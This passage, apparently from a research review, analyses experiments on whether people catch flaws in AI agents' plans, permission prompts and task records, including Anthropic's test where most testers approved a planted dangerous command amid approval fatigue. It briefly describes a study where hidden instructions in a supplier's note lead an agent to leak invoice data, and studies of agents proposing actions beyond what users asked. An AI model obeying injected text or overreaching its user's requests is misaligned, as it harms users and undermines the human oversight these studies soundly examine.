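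The assumptions prompt may still be useful, even though its results didn't differ significantly from the control group's. With groups this small, it would have had to reduce overreliance by at least about 10 percentage points to reach significance, even before the correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment could easily have missed an eight-point improvement, which a product team might be very happy with.

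Even the significant result is less secure than *p* = 0.008 implies. The reported statistics fit a test that treats 285 judgments as independent, but these came from 95 people in the two groups, who made three each. Someone who is careful with one judgment is likely to be careful with the others, so the judgments are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the *p*-value too small.

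Second, the groups finished with different numbers of people. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the conditions in rotation and attribute the differences to dropouts. If so, each group must have started with about 60 people or more, and at least a quarter of the assumptions group must have dropped out. If the less patient people left, those who remained would have been better reviewers regardless of the prompt. The prompt itself seems unlikely to have caused the losses, though, because the group with both prompts had to answer the same questions and more, and it finished with only one person fewer than the control group.

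The assumptions group revised its readiness ratings significantly more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant once Ghosh and colleagues accounted for differences between participants. The measure also counted changes in either direction, including from a right judgment to a wrong one.

### A model in the appendix that points the other way

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates how each prompt affected the odds of accurate feedback while allowing for differences between people and tasks. This method is better than the simple tests because it accounts for each person giving several judgments. But its results contradict the raw ones. The assumptions group had the most accurate feedback in the raw data, but in the model its odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group (odds ratio 0.45, *p* = 0.002).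 Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two sets of results as consistent.

The likeliest explanation is that the model was predicting inaccurate feedback, and that somebody mislabelled the outcome. The following table shows the model's estimates as printed, and what they would be if the labels were reversed:

| Prompt | Accurate feedback, as printed | Accurate feedback, if reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
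| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| None | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

The reversed column puts the groups in the same order as the raw data. The model also shows people doing better on the flawed tasks, whereas in the raw data they did worse. Every participant completed all five tasks, so allowing for differences between people could hardly reverse that result. The appendix also concludes at one point that the assumptions prompt made people less likely to judge *incorrectly* whether there was an error, which makes sense only if the model was predicting mistakes.

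But the paper defines the outcome as one for a correct judgment and zero otherwise, and reversing the labels would still leave some oddities. The appendix reports that the difference between the assumptions group and the control group was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.33), but correcting the original *p*-value of 0.002 for six comparisons should give about 0.01. The model also estimates a gap of 25 percentage points between the assumptions and what-if groups, whereas the raw test statistics imply a gap in accuracy of only about 12.

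The labels are much more likely to be reversed than correct, but confirming this would take the original data or a correction from the researchers. If they are reversed, the assumptions prompt more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt, which would be the paper's best evidence that a forcing prompt helps. If they are correct, the prompt made feedback much less accurate. Even a confirmed reversal would not show how much of the improvement came from catching errors and how much from fewer false alarms, because the model combines flawed and sound tasks.

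For now, the experiment gives fairly good evidence that the assumptions prompt works better than the what-if prompt on these tasks, but not whether the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt. Letting each prompt's effect vary with people's traits did not significantly improve the model's fit, so there is no sign that the prompts mainly help certain kinds of people. *To Trust or to Think* did find such a pattern, for people who enjoy thinking.

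### What people did while thinking aloud

In a separate set of sessions, 12 people did three of the tasks on a video call with a researcher and said what they were thinking as they worked. Before any prompt appeared, only four read the plan first and used it to judge the draft. Five focused mainly on the draft, and three consulted the plan when they needed it. Seven of the 12 did not look at the source material until the AI had produced its plan and draft.

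Twelve people are too few to estimate how common each habit is. Still, if the online participants behaved similarly, many in the control group may never have examined the plan closely, and the prompts may have worked partly by making people read it. In the calls, people who had skipped the plan had to go back to it to answer the questions, and many also reopened the source material. One participant had skimmed the draft of the app report and didn't know how to begin checking it. In response to the assumptions prompt, this person returned to a particular step, which seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the reviews.

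Each participant tried the assumptions prompt, the what-if prompt and no prompt. Six liked the assumptions prompt best, four preferred the what-if prompt and one preferred none. Those who favoured the assumptions prompt said it gave their checking some structure. Some people found the what-if prompt deeper but more tiring, and one said it interrupted their thinking. These preferences may be less reliable because people repeated the same two tasks with each prompt, so they already knew the plans by the second round.

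The online participants rated the two prompts together as significantly more helpful than either prompt alone, although the combination did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce overreliance. Perceived helpfulness is therefore a poor guide to which prompt to build into a product. Being asked more questions may feel more thorough. According to the abstract, people perceived the what-if prompt as the most helpful, but its rating did not differ significantly from that of the assumptions prompt, and the combination scored higher than both.

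The prompts did not noticeably add to the work, as average ratings of mental effort, time pressure and frustration were similar in all four groups. But the participants were paid by the hour to review documents. Someone who has to answer the same question before every plan, ten times a day, may find the prompts more burdensome.

### The effect of showing the draft with the plan

The experiment is limited as evidence about plan review mainly because participants saw the finished draft along with the plan, whereas a user who approves a plan before an agent starts has no draft. In the app task, a participant could ignore the plan, notice that the draft hardly mentions the broken reminders, and still receive credit for finding the error. Similarly, a participant could notice that the mayor's summary contains no action items without realising that the plan never called for any.

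This could bias the results in either direction. The draft makes the consequences of a bad step visible, which should raise the detection rate. But it also gives people several hundred words of fluent text to read, and five of the 12 people in the calls concentrated on that text. Some of them might have read the plan more carefully without the draft.

The essay task was supposed to be free of errors, but its draft, written for a meeting with a health ministry, cites a study by the name of the text file that mentioned it. A careful reader would want to change that and, depending on how the researchers coded the comment, could have been counted as wrongly doubting sound output.

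The instructions also differed from an ordinary approval prompt. Participants had to write feedback on every task and knew the researchers would assess its quality, so they had more reason to look for faults than the charity secretary with the incomplete mailing list. They also had less to lose than the secretary if they missed one.

### Judging a robot's plan before it runs

A smaller experiment avoids the problem with the draft. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, showed 30 people plans for a robot that has to move balls between rooms with its two grippers. The participants accepted or rejected each plan and earned a bonus for accurate verdicts. They saw only a list of movements, with no finished work.

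Each person judged two plans from each of four planners. One was a conventional search program, whose plans were always correct. The other three used a language model, GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of those planners' plans to be wrong. A wrong plan might tell the robot to leave a room it was not in, or fail to deliver one of the balls.

| Planner | Flawed plans | What people saw before their verdict | Correct verdicts |
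| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search program | None | The plan | 88% |
| Language model | Half | The plan | 76% |
| Language model with explanation | Half | The plan, whether it was correct, and why | 88% |
| Language model with revision | Half | The plan, then a revised version | 69% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Every plan from the search program was sound, so the errors in the first row are all false alarms, a rate of 12%. The second row includes both false alarms and missed flaws. If people also rejected 12% of the language model's sound plans, a rough estimate is that they caught 64% of its flawed ones. Participants learned after each verdict whether the plan had been correct, which may have made them more willing to accept the search program's second plan than any plan from the language model.

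If 64% is about right, people missed roughly one flawed plan in three, even though they had a financial reason to be careful and could check every plan completely by tracing the robot's movements. Few plans for office work or programming can be checked that fully. But following balls and grippers from room to room is tedious, and someone reviewing a plan in their own field could draw on background knowledge.

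The improvement with explanations was statistically significant (*p* = 0.020), but it is little evidence of whether explanations help people think, because each explanation stated whether the plan was right or wrong before participants gave their verdict. Surprisingly, 12% of verdicts were still incorrect. A real agent could not supply such explanations, since an agent that could reliably identify its wrong plans would not need to present them.

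The result for revised plans is more relevant to actual products, because asking for a revision is the usual way to correct a plan in Claude Code, and the user then has a second plan to check. Participants chose one of two lines where the revision should start, and the model rewrote the plan from there, with no guarantee that the new version was correct. They judged the revised plans slightly less accurately than unrevised ones. With 30 people the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.285), but Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected and read it less critically, which deserves a larger test.

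### How little direct evidence there is

These appear to be the only two published experiments that planted errors in AI-written plans mainly to test whether people would notice them. Together they involved 244 people, five writing tasks and a puzzle about a robot. In a third experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), covered in the next section, people could edit imperfect plans for everyday tasks such as bookings and payments before an agent carried them out, and some people missed the errors.

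Researchers have studied a related question for longer in military and industrial automation. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes studies in which operators accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones when the system showed more of its reasoning. But a "plan" in this literature can be much simpler than an AI agent's. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, for instance, the participant chooses between Plan A and Plan B, which are two vehicles that could carry out a mission. Choosing between two options with known strengths is easier than noticing that something is missing from a list of steps.

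More recent experiments with AI agents have mostly concerned finished work. Dissanayake and colleagues put defects in an agent's code, not its plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that states a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent has made. This resembles the assumptions prompt, except that users read the assumptions instead of working them out. People found errors faster with the display and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

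Neither experiment that planted flaws in plans tested professionals reviewing plans for their own work, and both used plans from GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. Nobody seems to have published how often programmers catch flaws when they read a plan for changes to their own project and decide whether to let the agent begin, a decision Claude Code's users face every day.

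## An experiment in which people could edit sound and faulty plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju let people edit an agent's plans before the agent carried them out. On average, editing made the plans slightly worse. People rarely fixed the faulty plans, and some people introduced errors into sound ones.

### Six tasks and four groups

The 248 participants were crowd workers from Prolific. Each gave six everyday tasks to an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2023. The agent worked in a simulation, so it moved no real money and booked no real flights.

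The tasks came from UltraTool, a collection of test problems that Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Planning, Creation, Usage*, built to measure how well language models plan and use tools. The researchers chose three tasks with sound plans and three with imperfect ones. They did not plant the flaws, but they knew what each one was:

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Rating out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
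| Buy 10,000 euros, then sell 5,000 dollars | Both transactions are in one step | 2 |
| Check a credit card debt, repay it and look up the next bill | No step finds the full card number | 3 |
| Book a TV repair and report the reservation number | The last step matches none of the agent's tools | 3 |
| Set weekday alarms, with a different time on Thursday | None | 5 |
| Book flights from London to Amsterdam and back | None | 5 |
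| Plan a week in Japan and find hotels | None | 5 |

The experiment independently varied whether people could edit the agent's plan and whether they could supervise the agent as it carried the plan out. One group of 63 people could do neither and had to accept whatever the agent planned and did. Another 64 people could only supervise, 61 could only edit, and 60 could do both.

People who could edit saw the plan as a numbered outline, with main steps (1, 2, 3) and sub-steps (2.1, 2.1.1). They could rewrite the text of any step, add a step, delete one along with its sub-steps, or split one main step into two. A button showed which actions the agent could take.

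The split tool existed because the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so if a step called for two actions, the agent would probably skip one. The tutorial explained this. The rule was specific to the experiment. In UltraTool, the tool calls belong to the sub-steps, and one main step can contain several calls.

People who could supervise saw each action before the agent took it. They could let it proceed, write feedback and get a new proposal, or choose the action themselves and fill in its details. Afterwards they could ask the agent to try the step again. But they could not return to the plan, even if they now saw that it was missing a step.

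### How the researchers scored plans and trust

The researchers rated every edited plan themselves on a five-point scale:

1. The plan does not cover the task's requirements.
2. It covers them but breaks the format, for example by putting two actions in one main step.
3. At least one step would lead to the wrong kind of action.
4. The actions are right, but some details are missing or wrong.
5. The plan covers everything, with all the necessary details.

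They also compared the agent's actions with a reference list for each task. Harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search, did not count against the agent.

To measure calibrated trust, the researchers asked people whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. An answer scored 1 if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated below 5, and 0 otherwise. The researchers scored a second question, about the execution, the same way against the agent's actual result.

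Participants earned £8.10 an hour, plus 5p for every top-rated plan and every correct result. The researchers recruited 347 people, then excluded those who failed an attention check and four others who had produced low-quality plans for more than three of the six tasks. Only one of the original plans was rated below 3, so only people who could edit could have produced that many low-quality plans. Excluding these four makes editing look a little better than it was.

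### What people changed

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 (86%) changed at least one plan. That is far more editing than the makers of Gemini Deep Research described, but these participants had just completed a tutorial on editing and could earn a bonus for a good plan. The figure also includes anyone who changed a single word in one plan, along with anyone who reworked all six.

Ninety people used the buttons for changing the outline. Altogether they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. These totals leave out changes to the wording.

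More than half of the recorded edits were deletions, although only the TV repair plan needed one. The currency plan needed a split and the credit card plan needed an extra step. One participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed", so some people may have been tidying up rather than correcting errors. Deleting sub-steps was risky because the agent took details such as dates and amounts from them.

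### Plan quality after editing

The average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.6 in the group that could only edit and to 3.7 in the group that could also supervise:

| Task | Original plan | After editing (edit only) | After editing (edit and supervise) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
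| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

The drop was statistically significant overall, for each of the three sound plans, and for the TV repair. Only the currency plan improved significantly.

A plan rated 5 can't improve, so any mistake in editing the sound plans was bound to lower their average rating. It is more surprising that editing hardly improved the imperfect plans. Their average rating was 2.7 before editing, and afterwards it was 2.6 in one group and 2.7 in the other.

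People who could edit probably spoiled about 40 of the 363 sound plans they started with, or one in nine. Across the whole study, 717 plans had the top rating when the agent began to carry them out. The 127 people who could not edit had three sound plans each, or 381 in total, which leaves 336 for the people who could edit. Those people must therefore have spoiled at least 27 sound plans. The real number is probably higher because the 336 also include some faulty plans that people had repaired.

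### The currency task, where editing helped a few people

In the currency task, the agent's plan had two main steps. Step 1 was to log in, and step 2 was to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with one group of sub-steps for buying euros and another for selling dollars. The plan covered everything in the request, but the agent could take only one action for step 2, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped without selling the dollars.

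To repair the plan, a participant had to split step 2 where the sale of dollars began and write a heading for the new step 3. The agent never completed the task when participants could not edit the plan. It succeeded for 10% of those who could only edit and 13% of those who could also supervise. The improvement was significant, but only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit got both transactions done.

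The success rate was 0% in the group that could only supervise execution. Even if someone noticed that the agent had not sold the dollars, no step remained in which they could make it do so. Users could fix this flaw only during plan review.

The flaw is also odd, because comparing the plan with the request would not have revealed anything missing. To see the problem, participants had to remember a rule from the tutorial and apply it to a plan that would have been clear to a human assistant. The low success rate shows that few people did this, which is different from failing to notice that a plan contradicts their request.

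### The alarm task, where editing did harm

In the alarm task, the agent had to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning, then cancel Thursday's and replace it with one at 8:00 in the evening. The plan had a main step for each of these, and the agent usually carried it out correctly. It succeeded for 95% of people who could neither edit the plan nor supervise, and for 89% of those who could only supervise. Among people who could edit the plan, the success rate was 75% without supervision and 82% with it.

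Bad edits explain nearly all of this drop. When the researchers excluded the plans that people had made worse, the success rates in the two editing groups rose to 94% and 88%, almost the same as in the groups that could not edit.

The paper doesn't list the harmful edits, but two features of the plan could have prompted them. Its first heading is "Set the alarm for every day", while the sub-step below it specifies Monday to Friday, so a careful reader might well have tried to resolve the contradiction. The plan also sets an alarm for Thursday only to cancel it. A participant could have decided to set alarms for the other four mornings and a separate one for Thursday evening. That would produce the alarms the user wanted but wouldn't match the reference list, so the researchers may have counted some sensible simplifications as failures.

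### Whether the agent completed the tasks

Averaged over all six tasks, the group that could both edit and supervise did best and the group that could only edit did worst, but none of the differences between these averages was significant:

| Task | Neither | Supervise only | Edit only | Edit and supervise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
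| TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Supervision made a significant difference only in the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but at the second step the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who supervised could override that choice, and about a fifth of them ended up with the right trip. The others mostly let the wrong itinerary through, although nearly everyone who could supervise (114 of 124) stepped in at least once during the six tasks.

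The researchers conclude that involving users in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide for developers, goes further. Citing the study, it recommends that for many critical systems the agent should plan alone and the user should supervise execution. An expert would approve the plan only in the highest-risk cases. The results give this advice little support, since the group that worked this way had a success rate of 53%, compared with 54% for the group that did nothing.

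The researchers also analysed why the agent failed. It succeeded only 1.8% of the time with plans rated 1 or 2, 59% with plans rated 3 or 4, and 66.7% with plans rated 5. Even with a perfect plan, then, it failed a third of the time.

They then looked at 235 failures that occurred despite a top-rated plan. In 49% the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, in another 49% it failed at some step to produce a valid action, and in the remaining 3% it chose the wrong action. Judging by the success rates for each task, roughly 200 of these failures came from the trip to Japan. In the other two tasks with sound plans, the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time when it had a top-rated plan. The 66.7% therefore reflects one difficult step in one task more than it reflects how often agents fail to follow good plans.

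### Trust in sound and faulty plans

Calibrated trust in the plans averaged 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. Half of the original plans were sound, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 0.50.

The scores for individual tasks look very much like the result of such a habit. Calibrated trust was between 0.75 and 0.97 on the sound plans and between 0.03 and 0.27 on the imperfect ones. Editing did not significantly improve calibrated trust on any task, and it significantly reduced it on the alarm plan.

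The people who could not edit provide the clearest evidence, because they all judged the same six plans. They distrusted 13% of the imperfect plans (their detection rate) and 13% of the sound ones (their false alarm rate), so by this measure they could not tell the two apart. People did better in the robot experiment by Chen and colleagues, where they could check every movement against fully stated rules.

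There is a problem with these scores, though. The question was whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers marked the answers against their own rating of the plan. The two did not always agree, as the group that could neither edit nor supervise shows:

| Task | Rating of the plan | People who trusted it | Correct results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
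| Credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Someone who trusted the credit card plan received a score of 0, even though the agent completed the task 78% of the time. According to the paper's appendix, the agent can't complete every part of this task without the missing step, which is hard to reconcile with the 78%. Someone who trusted the plan for the Japan trip received a score of 1, even though the agent almost always got the trip wrong.

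By either standard, this group trusted good and bad plans about equally. On average, 87% trusted the credit card, alarm and flight plans, which usually worked, and 87% trusted the other three, which failed more often than not.

The researchers report that a plan's rating correlated strongly with calibrated trust (0.72) but barely with whether people trusted the plan (0.06). They infer from the first correlation that people calibrate their trust well when the plan is good. But people who trust every plan would produce the same correlation, because they would be right about the good plans and wrong about the bad ones.

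The researchers explain this by saying that the faulty plans looked plausible. All six were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant saw no room for improvement in them, and another mostly left them alone because "they looked fine", while admitting that a couple clearly needed more work.

This explanation is probably right, but the flaws were also hard for an outsider to find. To fix the credit card plan, a participant had to realise that the agent needed the full card number and could look it up. In the TV repair plan, the last step was to send the user the reservation number, which the user had asked for. According to the researchers, the correct edit was to delete that step, because no tool matched it and the agent might book the repair again. But a participant who carefully compared the plan with the request would have kept it.

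All three flaws therefore concerned how this particular agent worked, and none plainly contradicted the request. The charity secretary from the first section had a better chance of finding the missing opt-out step, because the request mentioned it. The study is good evidence that people accept plans whose flaws depend on technical details they barely know, but weaker evidence that they would fail to notice when a plan does something they didn't ask for.

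Trust in the results was better calibrated, at 0.64 overall, but in the group that could neither edit nor supervise, 63% misjudged the outcome of the trip to Japan. People who knew more about language models were no better at judging plans, and those who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging results.

### Workload and confidence

Editing and supervising both made the work harder, as measured by the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Being able to edit significantly affected ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while being able to supervise affected ratings of effort and of how well people thought they had done. The group that did both took longer, so the researchers paid its members for ten minutes more than the planned half-hour. Whether the extra time and effort are worthwhile depends on a break-even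 calculation, given in a later section.

People who could edit were also significantly less confident in the plans, and people who could supervise were less confident in the execution. The group that could do neither was the most confident in both. General trust in the agent, measured with a separate questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the groups.

The people who edited were less confident, but their calibrated trust did not improve, so they seem to have become less sure of plans in general without getting better at picking out the faulty ones. Some of their doubt may have been about their own edits, since participants asked for an undo button, which the editor did not have.

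### How far the results apply to other users

As in most such experiments, participants worked on somebody else's tasks and had little to lose, at most 10p per task. They also lacked knowledge that real users would have, such as which sights in Japan they care about most.

The study can't show whether people are more careful with risky tasks, because risk and plan quality varied together. A small pilot group had rated all three tasks with imperfect plans as high-risk, and all three with sound plans were low-risk.

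People with more experience and better tools may not do much better. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, a separate team (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 staff members at an industrial research lab to repair plans for questions that needed several agents. All 13 used language models at least daily. They could run part of a plan, see what happened and then change it, the kind of flexibility that *Plan-Then-Execute* recommends. Each person used a basic editor and an advanced one that could, for example, merge or split steps automatically. The advanced editor made some of the work easier, but people produced slightly better plans with the basic one.

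He and colleagues also observed that participants checked intermediate results carefully early in a session but later accepted plausible ones without checking them. They attribute this to fatigue. The sessions lasted up to almost three hours in total, and 13 people are too few for firm conclusions. The study had no group that left the plans unedited, so it can't show whether editing helped overall.

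### What a stronger model would change

With a current model, editing plans would probably do much less harm and much less good than it did in the experiment. An agent that can take several actions for one step would complete both currency transactions without editing. It would also be more likely to interpret a plan correctly after a user had reorganised it clumsily, and much less likely to produce an invalid action or choose the wrong itinerary. The success rates in the tables are therefore out of date, including the drop of 7 to 20 percentage points after users edited the alarm plan.

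Users of current agents can also often describe a change in words and let the model rewrite the plan. This makes them less likely to break its format by accident, but the model may make mistakes in the rewrite. In a separate test, He and colleagues deliberately damaged plans for maths problems and gave a model correct instructions for repairing them. When the model rewrote the whole plan, the new version led to the right answer 84% of the time, although every plan had done so before it was damaged.

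The findings about the readers are less likely to change as models improve. People trusted the faulty plans as often as the sound ones because a numbered list that covers most of the request looks trustworthy, and stronger models write more convincing lists. Most users will still know little about how an agent turns a step into actions. Once models stop making obvious mistakes, the remaining flaws should be harder to spot.

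Better models also write fewer faulty plans, so editing has fewer chances to help. Half of the plans in this experiment were faulty. Suppose people repair one faulty plan in nine and spoil one sound plan in nine, roughly the rates here for the currency plan and the sound plans. If half of all plans are faulty, the repairs and the damage cancel out. If only one plan in 20 is faulty, people spoil 19 plans for every one they repair. For this kind of editing to do more good than harm, an agent that writes better plans would also have to make people much less likely to spoil sound ones.

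## Planted errors in permission prompts and in records of finished work

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 910 of 1,053 people approved a permission prompt for a command that the company describes as clearly dangerous. There are few experiments on plans, so this section covers how well people catch errors at the checkpoints that come after a plan, and which of those results should also hold for plans.

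### One dangerous command per session

In manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A user fixing a bug may approve test runs and edits one at a time for an hour.

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it.

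The post doesn't list the commands. An automated checker blocked 89% of them, so most can't have been very hard to recognise for someone who understood them. But the post also doesn't report how much programming experience the testers had, and some may have approved a command they didn't understand.

We also have no false alarm rate for the testers. The closest substitute is the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's ordinary users reject. If the testers also rejected about 3% of harmless prompts, they were only a little more likely to block a dangerous command than a safe one. Their *d′* would be about 0.8, compared with 2.5 for the careful reader in the first section.

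### Why people caught less after 50 prompts

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic had already called this kind of decline "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The AI company Perplexity considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability of confirmation prompts, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

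Repetition could cause the decline in several ways. The prompts look alike and the answer is nearly always yes, so users can get into the habit of clicking before they have read anything. They also get tired and want to finish.

A third possibility is that testers learn from experience that prompts are rarely dangerous. Suppose a tester starts out believing that one prompt in 20 is dangerous, about as firmly as if they had already seen 20 prompts. After 50 harmless ones, a sensible estimate is one in 70. Reading a prompt still takes as long, but by that estimate it is less than a third as likely to reveal a problem. Unlike fatigue, this change would not go away with rest.

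The decline could also come from differences between people. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the testers who saw it after 50 prompts were different people from those who saw it early. Slow, careful readers probably got through fewer prompts. Suppose a third of testers read every prompt and catch half of the dangerous commands, while the others read nothing and catch none. The overall detection rate is then about 17%. If only one in ten of those who reach a fiftieth prompt is a reader, the rate at that point is 5%, even though nobody has become less careful.

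To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to place the dangerous command at random and compare only testers who completed long sessions. In the post, Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the position or report how many testers were in each group. If mid-session detection was between 5% and 17%, the late group had at most about 300 testers, of whom about 15 blocked the command. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance unless the late group was much smaller.

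Some of the decline is probably real fatigue, because users report it themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about permission requests, and 34% of the 107 who answered said they had become less careful over time. The true share could be higher, because people may be reluctant to admit this.

But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and still let more than 870 through. Either most testers arrived with the habit of clicking yes, or they never saw a reason to read closely.

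Fatigue can also lead people to turn the prompts off. Of 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 partly to user review, and in 80 the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. An experiment that shows every participant every prompt can't measure this effect.

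### How far to trust the 13.6%

As in most tests with planted flaws, the participants had nothing of their own at stake. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably be more careful, but the participants may have been more alert than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

The swap may have made the harmful commands easier to notice. In real use, a harmful command usually follows from what the agent is already doing, so it looks like the next step. Anthropic's commands replaced a prompt that belonged to the task, and at least some must have seemed out of place. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 64% said they check unexpected requests more carefully, and 48% said they read permission requests carefully in general. The survey respondents were not Anthropic's testers, but the contrast with the 13.6% in Anthropic's test is a reason to be cautious about how carefully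 people say they read.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It used the experiment to justify making automatic review the default, and poor human performance strengthened that case. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Cat Wu of Anthropic had told an audience a month earlier that forthcoming evaluations would show risks "far lower than the average human reviewer", though the company may have had the data by then. A more serious concern is that Anthropic used the average tester as the standard. In March, it had written that switching to automatic review was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

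None of this makes it likely that the true figure for similar testers is, say, 60%. The vendor recorded a yes or no from more than a thousand people. The result is good evidence that most people miss a rare dangerous command in a stream of routine ones when they have little at stake, but much weaker evidence about experienced engineers working on their own production systems.

### Prompts where bad requests are common

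Two smaller experiments found much higher detection rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are fine, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

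Each of four groups of 20 saw a different amount of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests denied | Safe requests denied | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

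The second column is the detection rate and the third is the false alarm rate. Both rose as people saw more information, so some of the improvement came from people being more willing to say no. But *d′* also rose, from about 1.3 in the first group to 1.8 in the last, so people also got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The gap between the last two groups could be due to chance. The larger gain came from showing people the restriction and the history at all.

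Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software. One group of 34 had to approve or deny each of 18 actions during a simulated day of e-mails, travel and purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The group blocked 60% of these and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

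Their answers depended heavily on the action. When the agent proposed calling the airport to confirm a flight, 88% approved, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. This is a looser test than Anthropic's, because a user might welcome an unrequested phone call. The result may still apply to plans with an irrelevant step, which people may well accept if the step seems helpful and has no downside for them.

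Detection rates were therefore 45% to 76% in the first experiment, 60% in the second and 14% in Anthropic's. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is how often something was wrong. Half of the requests were bad in the first experiment and seven of 18 in the second, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones. Participants in the two smaller studies also had only to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done. Hossain and colleagues warn that when violations are rare, habituation becomes the main risk.

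### Checking what an agent has already done

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of people who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records each step with explanations and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, so there were 28 participants altogether. The researchers used mistakes that the agent had made by itself rather than planting errors.

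In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plans, take over the browser or try again. Only one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong. In that attempt, the record listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained only two. Five of ten attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site were wrong, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section.

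The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this in the long record of the agent's work, but none reached the correct figure. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the ticket price.

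### Three summaries and a new display

In the other two studies, participants looked at a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The questions came from AssistantBench, a collection of web research tasks.

The second study compared three ways to summarise the record. The first was a flowchart of the agent's actions, the second was a short text with links to evidence, and the third was a "specification". This listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed along the way. The third study combined a specification with the full record and compared this new display with the ordinary record:

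| Study and display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers doubted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second: flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 |
| Second: text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 |
| Second: specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 |
| Third: ordinary record | 13 of 24 (54%) | 2 of 24 |
| Third: new display | 13 of 24 (54%) | 0 of 24 |

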